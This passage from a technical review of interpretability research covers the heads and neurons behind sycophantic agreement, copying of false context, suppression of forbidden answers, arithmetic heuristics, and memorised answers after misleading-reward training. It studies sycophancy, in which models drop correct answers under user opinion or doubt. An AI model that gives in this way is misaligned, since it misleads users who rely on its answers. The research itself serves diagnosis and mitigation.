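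To test causation, they swapped activations between the two runs at the layer where the runs diverged most. They give this as layer 32 for Llama, but elsewhere put the peak near layer 23. Copying activations from the plain run into the opinion run reduced sycophancy by "36%", probably meaning percentage points, though they don't state the unit. Copying in the other direction raised it to 47%.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a patch at layer 32 copies an answer the model has already worked out and does not test the change around layer 19. With this patch, plain prompts should show the normal sycophancy rate for opinion prompts, which was 46–49% in similar conditions. Opinion prompts should fall to the rate without an opinion, or about 11% if the model is right on two-thirds of the questions. The gap between 47% and 11% is 36 points.

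Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appear to use expertise under some prompt wordings, although the paper also concludes that models ignore the user's expertise because they don't encode it. When the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else, Llama agreed with beginners 24% of the time and with advanced people 35% of the time. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were similar, at 23% and 34%. First-person claims of expertise made little difference in Llama, where sycophancy was 49% for beginners and 46% for advanced users.

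### Heads that carry the opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the opinion's influence before the answer becomes readable. They started with 2,476 MMLU questions from the sciences, medicine and engineering, and kept those that met four conditions:

1. The model answers correctly when the prompt contains no opinion.
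2. It still favours the correct option after that option trades letters with any of the wrong ones.
3. It still favours the correct option after the two options' texts trade places instead.
4. At least one wrong opinion makes the model score the user's option above the correct one.

For each remaining question, they used the wrong opinion with the strongest effect, so the sycophancy rate is 100% before any intervention. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 32.8% of the questions that met the first three conditions also met the fourth. A randomly chosen wrong opinion would presumably change fewer answers than that.

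The prompts with swapped letters also serve as a control. If helium moves from D to B, the model should change its answer from D to B even though nobody has stated an opinion. Chen and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last position from the plain run into the other two runs, one layer at a time. In the swapped prompts, the patch had almost no effect until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. In the opinion prompts, it began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12. Some information about the opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before an answer does.

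Patching single heads revealed two groups. From layer 17 onwards, mostly the same heads were influential whether an opinion or a swap had changed the answer (their effects in the two cases correlated at $r = 0.85$). These *answer retrieval heads* resemble the ones that Sun and colleagues found copying whichever option they attend to. In the earlier layers, a few heads, which Chen and colleagues call *opinion heads*, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion.

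The table shows what happened when they patched the strongest opinion heads from the plain run, and when they set single heads to zero.

| Model | Heads patched | Sycophancy after patching | Largest gain in accuracy with the opinion, one head set to zero | Largest loss on plain prompts, one head set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | 13.5% | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
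| Gemma-2-9B-it | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

The fall from 100% to 13.5% applies only to the selected questions. If the patch has no effect on the others, the share of reliably answered questions on which some wrong opinion changes the model's answer would fall from 32.8% to about 4.4%.

Setting a head to zero removes everything it does, so it could also lower accuracy on plain prompts. The losses there are small, and in Llama several heads can be set to zero together with little further loss, though the opinion is spread over more heads in the other two models. But plain accuracy on these questions starts at 100%, so the test can only detect harm to answers that were already secure.

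The selection also leaves out questions where the user could help the model. If the opinion heads carry the user's preferred answer whether or not it is right, removing them would make the model ignore good advice too. Running the same ablation on questions the model gets wrong, with the user stating the correct option, would show how much accuracy the model loses by ignoring that advice.

These heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's option instead of the answer. Chen and colleagues copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one and measured how much the wrong answer stated in the first question gained. Opinion heads had about one-fifth the effect of answer retrieval heads. The opinion heads don't depend on matching words. When the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it or its letter, eight of the ten strongest heads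 in Llama were the same as before.

This kind of sycophancy looks more like a routing failure than late overwriting. The late heads fetch the correct option when the user gives no opinion, so the information is available at that option's tokens. When the user does give one, the heads fetch the user's option instead, and the correct answer never leads at the last position. The control patch supports this better than the logit lens alone could.

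Instruction tuning appears to strengthen opinion heads that the base model already has. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but the tuned model's strongest heads had less than half as much effect in the base model (0.051 on average, against 0.116 after tuning). The effect of the late retrieval heads was nearly the same in both versions (0.117 and 0.118).

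### Doubt without an alternative

Users can also object without proposing another answer, for example by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In Llama, only four of the ten strongest early heads for this kind of pushback were also among the ten strongest for stated opinions. Some of the other six worked against sycophancy when the user proposed an answer.

Probes recovered the model's original correct answer from several of the pushback heads, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. This is plausible, but the conversation already contains the model's first reply at that point, so a probe could succeed on any head that attends to that reply. Measuring how each head changes the score of the original answer letter would test suppression more directly.

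In an earlier study of the same behaviour, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) used probes and steering instead of patching. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from the 817-question TruthfulQA benchmark and then expressed doubt. They trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept it. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy, while probes on attention heads were accurate for only a few heads in the middle layers.

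A probe trained on activations from the model's reply could reach such high accuracy just by detecting an apology, because a model that gives in tends to apologise.

Genadi and colleagues then added a multiple of each probe's direction $w$ to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a scale factor, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user's challenge.

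| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthful answers | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in the heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction in feed-forward layers | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering the attention heads worked best in both models. In Llama, steering them along a random direction produced a third of the 27-point improvement, so only about 18 points are specific to the probe direction. Steering the feed-forward layers or the residual stream in Llama did no better than using a random direction, even though probes on them were accurate.

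In Gemma, the effect includes correcting wrong answers as well as resisting pressure. Accuracy after the challenge rose from 42.6% to 53.6%. By calculation from the published rates, about 5 of the 11 points came from answers that stayed correct and the other 6 from wrong answers that the model corrected. In Llama, nearly all of the gain came from answers that stayed correct.

Both studies find that relatively few attention heads strongly influence sycophancy, but they don't establish that these are the same heads. They used different models, and a head that responds to steering doesn't necessarily carry the user's doubt when the model runs normally. The heads that Genadi and colleagues identified attend strongly to the user's disagreement, which is consistent with carrying the user's doubt. But they also attend strongly to the apology at the start of the model's own reply, which comes after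 the model has begun to give in.

How often pushback changes a correct answer varies greatly with the test. It changed 40.7% of Gemma-3-4B's correct answers on TruthfulQA, but 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Part of this difference comes from their screening, which kept only answers that stayed the same under every rearrangement of the options.

### False statements against stored facts

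A false statement in a document creates a similar conflict. If the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital, the model can copy "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from training.

For recall, the early feed-forward layers add facts about Poland to the residual stream at the word "Poland", and later attention heads move the relevant fact to the last position. Some heads do part of the recall themselves. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head whose value and output matrices turn a country's vector into one that favours its capital. For copying, a head attends from the last position to "London" in the prompt and raises that word's score. The answer depends on whether recall or copying contributes more.

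Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt when the prompt states the wrong capital for a country. They used 62,992 combinations of a country and a wrong capital. In Pythia-1.4B, they identified a *memory head* that promotes the city recalled from training and an *in-context head* that promotes the city in the prompt. Rescaling the memory head's value vectors made the model give the city from the prompt in 88% of cases and the recalled city in 4%.

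The intervention scaled the memory head by −0.7, which reversed its output, so the head suppressed the recalled city instead of just supporting it less. The 88% therefore measures how much the head can affect the answer, which may be more than it normally does. Promoting the recalled answer was harder, and the head's effect didn't necessarily carry over to other kinds of fact.

The models recalled the true capital more often for countries that appear often in their training data, and larger models did so more than smaller ones, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. The models were also less likely to copy a city from the prompt if that city was common in the data, as Beijing is.

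Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used a wider range of facts. A typical prompt reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They chose 10,000 facts that GPT-2 small completes correctly without the false statement, but the model preferred the false answer in 96% of these prompts. The logit lens shows the scores of both answers rising through the network, with the false answer, copied from the prompt, pulling ahead after the fifth of 12 layers. So on average, the fact was outweighed while its score was still rising, rather than erased by a late layer.

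The strongest heads all attended to the copied word, "Google", including those that favored the factual answer, "Apple". The heads favoring "Apple" mostly lowered the score of "Google" and did little to raise the score of "Apple". Increasing a few of the attention weights on "Google" substantially strengthened the factual answer.

Another 2024 paper, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* by Jin and colleagues, also traces such conflicts to particular components. It is less clear that attention heads are as specialised in larger models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

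### How training settles a conflict

Ordinary text does little to explain why a model prefers one cue over another, because the cues usually agree. For example, the most recent statement in a document tends to be correct and may also be the one that appears least often. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) built an artificial language in which two such cues always agree. The prompt contains both competing values, so the experiment doesn't test stored facts, but it shows how much the training data can determine which cue a model prefers.

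Each document assigns values to named slots and ends with a question about one of the slots. The correct answer is the slot's latest value, so if a slot receives "red" several times and then "blue" once, the answer is "blue". A model can get this right by choosing either the latest value or the rarest, because both rules give the same answer on every training document.

To find out which rule a trained model uses, Liao and Liang edited the documents. The sequence red, red, red, blue became red, blue, blue, blue. "Blue" is still the latest value, but "red" is now the rarest. They then measured the change

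$$\Delta = \left[\log \frac{p(\text{red})}{p(\text{blue})}\right]_{\text{edited}} - \left[\log \frac{p(\text{red})}{p(\text{blue})}\right]_{\text{original}}$$

$\Delta$ should be positive for a model that favours rare values, negative for one that favours repeated values, and close to zero for one that uses only the order.

They trained 75 transformers with 26 million parameters each, using 25 versions of the language and three random seeds per version. Every model reached at least 99.9% accuracy, but for one version, $\Delta$ was positive on 10% of the test documents with one seed, 48% with another and 98% with the third. This percentage varied by more than 30 points across seeds in 13 of the 25 versions. Both rules have the same training loss, so the data doesn't determine which one a model learns.

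The time at which models learned to look up the right slot was much more predictable. Before that, many used a positional shortcut, copying the value at a fixed distance from the end. If the answer is equally likely to be at any of $n$ distances, this shortcut is right $1/n$ of the time. Where $n$ was 3, the models stayed within 2% of that accuracy until they learned the lookup. Learning the lookup took about 4,200 to 6,100 steps on average, depending on the seed, when the old value was repeated three times, and about 400 steps when it was repeated twelve or more times.

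Testing too early gives misleading results. In 32 of the 75 models, the last measurement before the lookup appeared was strongly negative, as if the model preferred repeated values. These models could not yet match a question to its slot, so the result can't reflect a choice between the two rules. One model switched from favouring repeated values to favouring rare ones thousands of steps after its accuracy had reached 100%, with no visible change in its training loss.

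In language models, training can favour one rule if real training text separates the cues. But if the text hardly ever does, the heads that decide a conflict may differ between two models trained on the same data. Chen, Yu and Ortu and their respective colleagues can't rule this out, because they studied finished models from a single training run each.

### An instruction to withhold the right answer

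Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, studied prompts that forbid the correct answer and name no replacement, whereas the prompts discussed so far supply a rival answer. They told Llama-2-7b-chat to answer truthfully in a single word but never to use a certain word. For example, they forbade "California" and asked it to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The control prompt forbade "Florida" instead.

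Forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The dataset guarantees a large effect because it includes only facts that the model answers correctly in the controls and for which forbidding the correct answer cuts its odds at least a hundredfold.

The model's final residual stream is a sum of 1,057 terms: the original embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers. Wang and colleagues replaced these terms in the control run with those from the run where the answer was forbidden, starting with the most influential. Replacing 35 terms (28 heads and 7 feed-forward layers) was enough to match the full suppression. The 13-billion-parameter version needed 36, and the 70-billion-parameter version needed 34.

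Some of the remaining components must work against the suppression, because it grew beyond its normal level as more terms were replaced and then fell back sharply at the end. The method also measures only direct effects, so it would miss any indirect contributions from these components.

Many of the influential heads attend to the forbidden word and lower its score. The ten strongest put an average of 19.6% of their attention on it, compared with 0.9% for the rest. This is a form of *copy suppression*, in which a head attends to an earlier occurrence of a word and makes the model less likely to repeat it. McDougall and colleagues described such a head in GPT-2 small in 2023. The heads that Ortu and colleagues found lowering the score of "Google" act similarly.

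The heads in Llama-2 attended more to the forbidden word when it was the correct answer than when it was a wrong one, so information about the correct answer must have reached them before they acted. The model's replacement answers also suggest that it had ranked the candidates. If "Football" ranked first in the controls, followed by some near-synonyms and then "Tennis", the model would usually answer "Tennis" once "Football" was forbidden. Of all the conflicts here, this is the closest to a case where the model computes the correct answer and then suppresses it, but showing that the correct answer ranked first before the suppressing heads acted would require a lens readout at that point.

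The suppression is also unreliable. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model completed the Golden Gate sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. When the researchers described the assistant as being "from California" in the instructions, that rate fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the strongest suppressing head's earlier output raised the rate to 37.3%, and restoring three heads and four feed-forward layers raised it to 94.3%. The heads had suppressed "California" after an ordinary mention, as though it were forbidden. The researchers found no such failure in the 70-billion-parameter model, although they examined it less closely.

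### Shared and separate heads

The evidence suggests that different cues act through different heads, which feed into some shared heads near the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stated opinions and bare doubt mostly involve different early heads. None of the ten opinion heads meets the usual criteria for an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Ortu and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the copying of false statements to induction heads. The forbidden-word heads have a different function, which is to suppress a word without promoting an alternative.

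There is more overlap closer to the output. The answer retrieval heads work whether or not the prompt contains an opinion. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall* reports a head that contributes to both factual recall and tasks that depend only on the prompt, apparently by amplifying whichever answer is already ahead. Removing heads like these would damage correct answers as well as wrong ones.

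Most of these comparisons are between different models, and head numbers can't be compared across models. Llama-3.1-8B would suit a direct test, since researchers have already used it to study both user opinions and false statements. If patching the opinion heads also restored "Warsaw" when a document claims that Poland's capital is London, the heads would carry asserted answers in general, whereas no effect would mean they are specific to what the user believes.

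Any such test should include true statements as well as false ones, because following the context is often right. The word "Redefine" is close to an instruction to accept the new claim about the iPhone. A user may also know something that training data could not contain, such as that an order was cancelled this morning, and even then conclusions from the old status can persist in the cache. Doubt alone can help too. In experiments by Genadi and colleagues, it made Gemma-3-4B abandon a correct answer on 21% of the questions but correct a wrong one on 11%. An intervention that only makes a model less likely to change its answer would reduce both figures, and a test restricted to wrong opinions would count that as a success.

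## Feed-forward neurons, arithmetic heuristics and memorised answers

Feed-forward neurons do most of the computation when a language model completes an arithmetic prompt such as "226 − 68 =". The answer is not in the prompt, so attention heads cannot copy it as they can copy a wrong answer from a user's stated opinion or a document's false claim. Arithmetic is also the best-studied case in which a model may have only heuristics for a task.

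### A neuron as a rule

At the last position, a feed-forward layer reads the residual stream $h$ and adds up the outputs of its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_n m_n(h)\, v_n$$

Here $v_n$ is the fixed output vector of neuron $n$, and $m_n(h)$ is its activation. In older models such as GPT-J, the activation is a simple function of one match score, $m_n(h) = \sigma(k_n \cdot h + b_n)$. Llama and Qwen models multiply two such terms. If $w_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, and the final normalisation is treated as a fixed scale, the neuron changes the score of $t$ by

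$$m_n(h)\,(w_t \cdot v_n)$$

The neuron therefore works like an if–then rule, with $k_n$ setting the condition and $v_n$ the consequence. For example, if a neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector points towards the tokens "150" to "180", it raises the logits of all those tokens.

A single neuron can't apply every rule. If attention has added one vector for each operand to the stream, a neuron's inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both high enough to activate a neuron of the simpler type, at least one of the other two must be as well, even though those sums are 4 and 6. No such neuron can detect "the sum is exactly 5" directly from the operands, so a model needs intermediate steps even for one-digit sums.

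### Arithmetic Without Algorithms

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it examined relied neither on a general procedure that would work for any two numbers, such as adding digit by digit and carrying, nor on sums memorised from the training data. The paper first appeared in October 2024 and covers two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The main results are for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

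They located the circuit by taking calculations that the model gets right and patching in the activations of individual attention heads and feed-forward layers from a random other calculation, such as "21 + 17 =". Only a few heads mattered, and each copied information from one operand or the operator to the last position. Most of the feed-forward layers mattered. The first acted on the operands and the operator, while the middle and late ones acted at the last position. A probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards, where the circuit consists almost entirely of feed-forward layers.

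When everything outside the circuit was set to its average output, faithfulness was 0.96 across the four basic operations, which Nikankin and colleagues describe as 96% of the model's performance. Faithfulness here is based on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, so it doesn't measure accuracy. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has the highest logit, 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the model answers wrongly.

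Next, they patched neurons one at a time. Keeping the 200 most influential neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

Plots of each neuron's activation against the two operands show what these neurons respond to. On "226 − 68 =", one active neuron responds to results between 150 and 180, and another to results that end in 8. Both directly raise the score of "158". A third responds only to the second operand, when that operand's remainder after division by 50 is between 5 and 25. Neurons like this one often write information for later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

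An automated procedure then matched neurons to rules. For each calculation, it multiplied the neuron's activation by the score that the neuron's output vector gives the correct result. It then took the calculations with the highest products and checked how many fitted a candidate rule. An overlap above 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. But Nikankin and colleagues had derived the rules from such plots and compared each neuron with many rules, so some matches could be coincidental. This makes the ablations more important.

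The first ablation set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy was then measured on calculations that fit the rule and on calculations that don't, all of which the model normally gets right. The table gives averages over all rules.

| Operation | Accuracy where the rule fits (%) | Accuracy where it doesn't (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56 | 86 | 30 |
| Subtraction | 64 | 88 | 24 |
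| Multiplication | 80 | 89 | 9 |
| Division | 78 | 91 | 13 |

Removing the neurons also damages calculations that the rule doesn't cover, so only the extra damage to calculations it does cover is specific to the rule. This extra damage is large for addition and fairly small for multiplication.

The second ablation took one calculation at a time and removed neurons belonging to any of the rules that fit it. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This was true at every training checkpoint examined, starting with the earliest one that was good at arithmetic, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

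These results show that the answer is the sum of many partial contributions, but they are weaker evidence about where the neurons' inputs come from. The matching procedure favours neurons that promote the correct result. Removing those neurons would lower accuracy even if earlier layers had computed the result by a general procedure and these neurons only passed it to the output.

### How weak rules add up to one answer

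The example below uses 36 + 47 = 83, with invented scores. In case A, three rules are active, and none identifies 83 on its own. In case B, the neuron for 80–89 is less active, and a neuron for 70–79 is active when it shouldn't be.

| Rule | Answers it raises | Invented score, case A | Invented score, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is between 80 and 89 | 82, 83 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| The sum ends in 3 | 73, 83 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
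| The sum is odd | 73, 83 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The sum is between 70 and 79 | 73 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Total for 83** | | **5.0** | **3.5** |
| **Total for 73** | | **3.0** | **4.0** |
| **Total for 82** | | **2.0** | **0.5** |

The model answers 83 in case A and 73 in case B. All three correct rules are still active in case B, but their combined support for 83 is too weak.

Real errors in Llama 3 8B seem similar. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 calculations the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the errors. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was lower in the wrong ones, but only slightly, and the comparison leaves out support for the competing answers, which is just as important in case B.

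If the model uses only heuristics like these, it does not override a correct answer in case B, because it never had 83 as a finished result. A layer-by-layer readout could still suggest that it did. If the neuron for 70–79 is in the last layer, 83 leads by 3.5 to 3.0 until that layer, and then 73 overtakes it. This meets the definition of late overwriting, even though the earlier lead came from a partial total. The late feed-forward layers that appear to overwrite counts of repeated words may also be adding to a partial total.

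Removing the neuron for 70–79 would correct this sum, but the same neuron helps the model compute 36 + 37. In the film-review experiments, by contrast, the model had a usable method that did not depend on the heads that carried the actor's name.

### Later evidence on addition

A 2025 attribution graph of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku supports the idea of parallel rules and adds detail about how they connect. An attribution graph traces one answer back through *features* and estimates how much each feature contributes to later ones. Features are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations.

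For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92. Another handles the last digits, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

The graph describes a simplified replacement for the model, so interventions on the model itself are stronger evidence. Reversing the features for a final 6 changed the answer to 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends as if the model had added 9 and 9. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92.

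The addition-table feature is also active when the model predicts the year of a journal citation from the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Because the feature is used in such different contexts, it is more general than a memorised fact about one sum.

The graph also makes the boundary between heuristics and a correct procedure less clear. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the last digit is right and the size estimate is off by less than 5, only the correct sum fits both. For example, if the correct sum is 95, an estimate of 92 with a final 5 gives the right answer. If the estimate is 89, the closest number ending in 5 is 85, and the answer is wrong by ten. Two imprecise-looking rules can therefore form a method that is reliable within some range and fails outside it.

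The rules in the graph also work in sequence. Features for the operands feed the table entries, which then feed features for the sum. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, but this description fits the late neurons they classified better than it fits the whole computation.

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (April 2026) studied the order of events across layers. They applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model from 2022, using sets of 500 prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =".

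Numbers unrelated to the answer began to gain probability at about layer 9. For sums with numbers up to 99, the correct result appeared at about layer 26 and ranked first from layers 32–34. For larger numbers, it became a serious candidate only at layers 35–40, and its probability rose sharply in the last layer. If other models behave similarly, the late layers that might overwrite a correct sum are also the ones that normally produce it.

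The readouts are consistent with Nikankin and colleagues' account of which components do what. Each operand ranked first after some attention layer in nearly half of the prompts, but neither ever ranked first after a feed-forward layer. Attention layers appear to bring in the operands, and feed-forward layers appear to combine them. GPT-2 XL, which is poor at arithmetic, did not show this split, but one weak model is little evidence that the split makes a model good at arithmetic.

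Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that the model treats addition as a function, with one operand as its argument and the other gradually changing into the result. They base this partly on the finding that usually only one operand becomes visible in the lens. This is weak evidence, since the lens may miss the other operand. Their own results show that the lens can also reveal information late. The operator was influencing the answer long before the plus sign became the top token after attention layer 37, since swapping in the attention output from a subtraction at layer 14 already lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30 points.

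Whether a model uses the same method for numbers of different lengths is less certain. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) compared addition circuits in Gemma-2-2b for every combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. The circuits fell into groups, depending on whether the operands had the same length and whether one had a single digit. This would fit a model that uses several special-purpose methods. But the comparison covers only attention heads, on the assumption that feed-forward layers mainly retrieve facts, so it leaves out the components that did most of the arithmetic in Llama 3. Longer numbers also take more tokens, and the heads may differ partly because the digits are in different positions.

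### Wrong rewards and memorised answers in Qwen

Feed-forward layers can also store the answer to a particular question. The cue is then the question's familiar wording, and the shortcut answer may well be correct.

This possibility came up in research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. M. Wu and colleagues argued that the models had already seen the benchmark questions in their original training data, a problem called *contamination*.

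Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the components responsible. They compared the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on such misleading rewards. They hypothesise that the training makes the model recall stored answers instead of reasoning.

The evidence for contamination comes from two tests. In the first, the model saw only the beginning of a question and had to complete and answer it. On MATH-500, the trained version did much better at this on the questions that it had newly got right. It showed no clear improvement on LiveMathBench, which is supposed to be free of contamination. The second test measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives a text more probability. During training, perplexity fell for the answers to MATH-500 questions but rose for the full text. In the main control models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, it rose for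 both.

Yan and colleagues then patched activations from the trained version into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Patching feed-forward layers recovered much more than patching attention heads. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, feed-forward layers also had a higher summary score than attention heads (0.079 versus 0.050).

This supports a role for feed-forward layers, but it is weaker evidence about which layers are involved. Yan and colleagues propose that layers 18–20 trigger the recall and that layers from 21 onwards adapt to the new signal. But recovery was also high throughout the early layers and dropped only at layer 21, so the patching doesn't single out layers 18–20.

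The control models provide limited evidence. Llama and OLMo showed almost no recovery, but they had also gained little accuracy from the training, so a patch had little to recover. Qwen3-8B is more informative because it showed signs of contamination and improved a great deal, but its patching results resembled those of Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues attribute this to weaker contamination, but it could also mean that the patching pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-Math.

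In another experiment, they reset the feed-forward weights of a few layers to their values from before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the questions they call leaked, which the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards.

| Feed-forward weights reset | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 88 |
| Layers 18–20 | 86 | 72 |
| Layers 21–22 | 92 | 78 |
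| Original model, for comparison | 78 | 50 |

Resetting layers 18–20 lowers scores more, but it resets three layers instead of two. The loss per layer is 4 points on MATH-500, compared with 3 for the two-layer reset, and 5.3 points on MinervaMath, compared with 5. These differences are weak evidence that layers 18–20 have a special role.

The original model's 78% is a bigger problem, because the MATH-500 questions in this set are supposed to be ones it got wrong. Its answers may vary from run to run, in which case it could already produce many of the "leaked" answers before the reinforcement learning. The training may have made the model more consistent on these questions without activating any memory.

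Yan and colleagues got the most selective result by halving the activation of 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a probe at that layer classified a question as leaked. The probe flagged 79 of 128 newly correct MATH-500 questions, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. It flagged none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions and none of the 30 from the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, so the intervention didn't affect these newer questions. At least three-quarters of the answers to flagged questions stayed correct, so most of them don't depend on these neurons alone.

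Even if the model is recalling these answers, they aren't cases of answer override, because the final answers are correct. If the original model's reasoning gave wrong answers, there was also no correct reasoning for memory to displace. A paired test like the gift-card question would better distinguish recall from reasoning. Researchers could change a number in each MATH-500 question so that the published answer is no longer right. A model that relied on memory would still give the published answer, while one that reasoned would change its answer.

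### Memorised errors on top of working addition

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) created the conflict that is missing in Qwen by including some wrong answers in the training data of small transformers. They trained one four-layer model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the sums a random wrong answer. The model could reproduce those answers only by memorising them.

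The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct result for nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. At about step 5,000, it began to give the memorised answers instead. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the first digit of the answer to each mislabelled sum. At layer 2, the correct digit ranked first for about 50% of these sums and the memorised digit for about 10%, roughly chance. At layer 3, the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. So for around half of these sums, the last layer replaced a correct first digit with the memorised one. This is a much clearer case of late overwriting than the miscounts of repeated words, because the model could demonstrably add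 and its correct digit changed with the sum.

The change happens partly in neurons that already took part in addition. For 3536 + 4028, the correct answer is 7564 and the memorised one is 6108. Before memorisation, one influential neuron was active for sums of 2,000–4,000 and 7,000–9,000. Afterwards, its overall pattern was nearly the same, but its activation on 3536 + 4028 had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such exceptions *outlier heuristics*. When they restored the earlier activations in the upper feed-forward layers, the model largely lost its memorised answers but still added new numbers correctly.

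Memorised answers also depend on the reasoning components. A second model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require it to identify the mentor first. Removing information about the mentor from the residual stream substantially weakened memorised wrong answers, even though they don't logically require that step. It weakened correct answers to new questions even more. The circuit for new questions appeared to be contained in the circuit for memorised ones.

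Du and colleagues' addition results show that memorisation both builds on reasoning and overrides it. The model reuses the components that perform addition, but the memorised digit still replaces the correct one at the output. This partly contradicts their conclusion that memorisation "builds on, rather than overrides" reasoning.

Disrupting the reasoning weakens the memorised answers, but the reasoning stays largely intact when those answers are removed, so the dependence seems to be mainly one-way. If larger models work the same way, that would fit the Qwen result, where a selective intervention removed some suspected memorised answers and barely changed accuracy on newer questions. It would also mean that a component can be necessary for a memorised answer without storing it.

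## Key-value cache experiments

The last token of a prompt gets all its information about the other tokens from the key-value cache. Patching that token, as in the hidden-constraint experiments, changes the information it has gathered up to some layer but not the cached keys and values of earlier tokens. Such a patch therefore can't show whether the model computes its answer at the last token or computes most of it at earlier tokens and stores the result in the cache. Cache experiments change the stored keys and values directly. If replacing the entries for the tokens between a cue and the question changes the answer, and replacing the entry for the cue alone doesn't, the model had already computed its conclusion before the last token.

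### Replacing, recomputing and blocking

A prompt might give an order's status as "pending", then state a cancellation policy, and end by asking what to do. The status might then change to "shipped".

The smallest intervention overwrites the cached entry for the status, which consists of the keys and values that every layer stored for that word. All later entries still come from the run with "pending". The answer will change only if the last token, or a token generated after the edit, attends directly to the status.

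A larger intervention also recomputes every entry after the status. This produces exactly the cache the model would have built from the new prompt, because earlier entries don't depend on the status. Researchers can also do the reverse of the first edit, replacing the later entries and keeping the old status.

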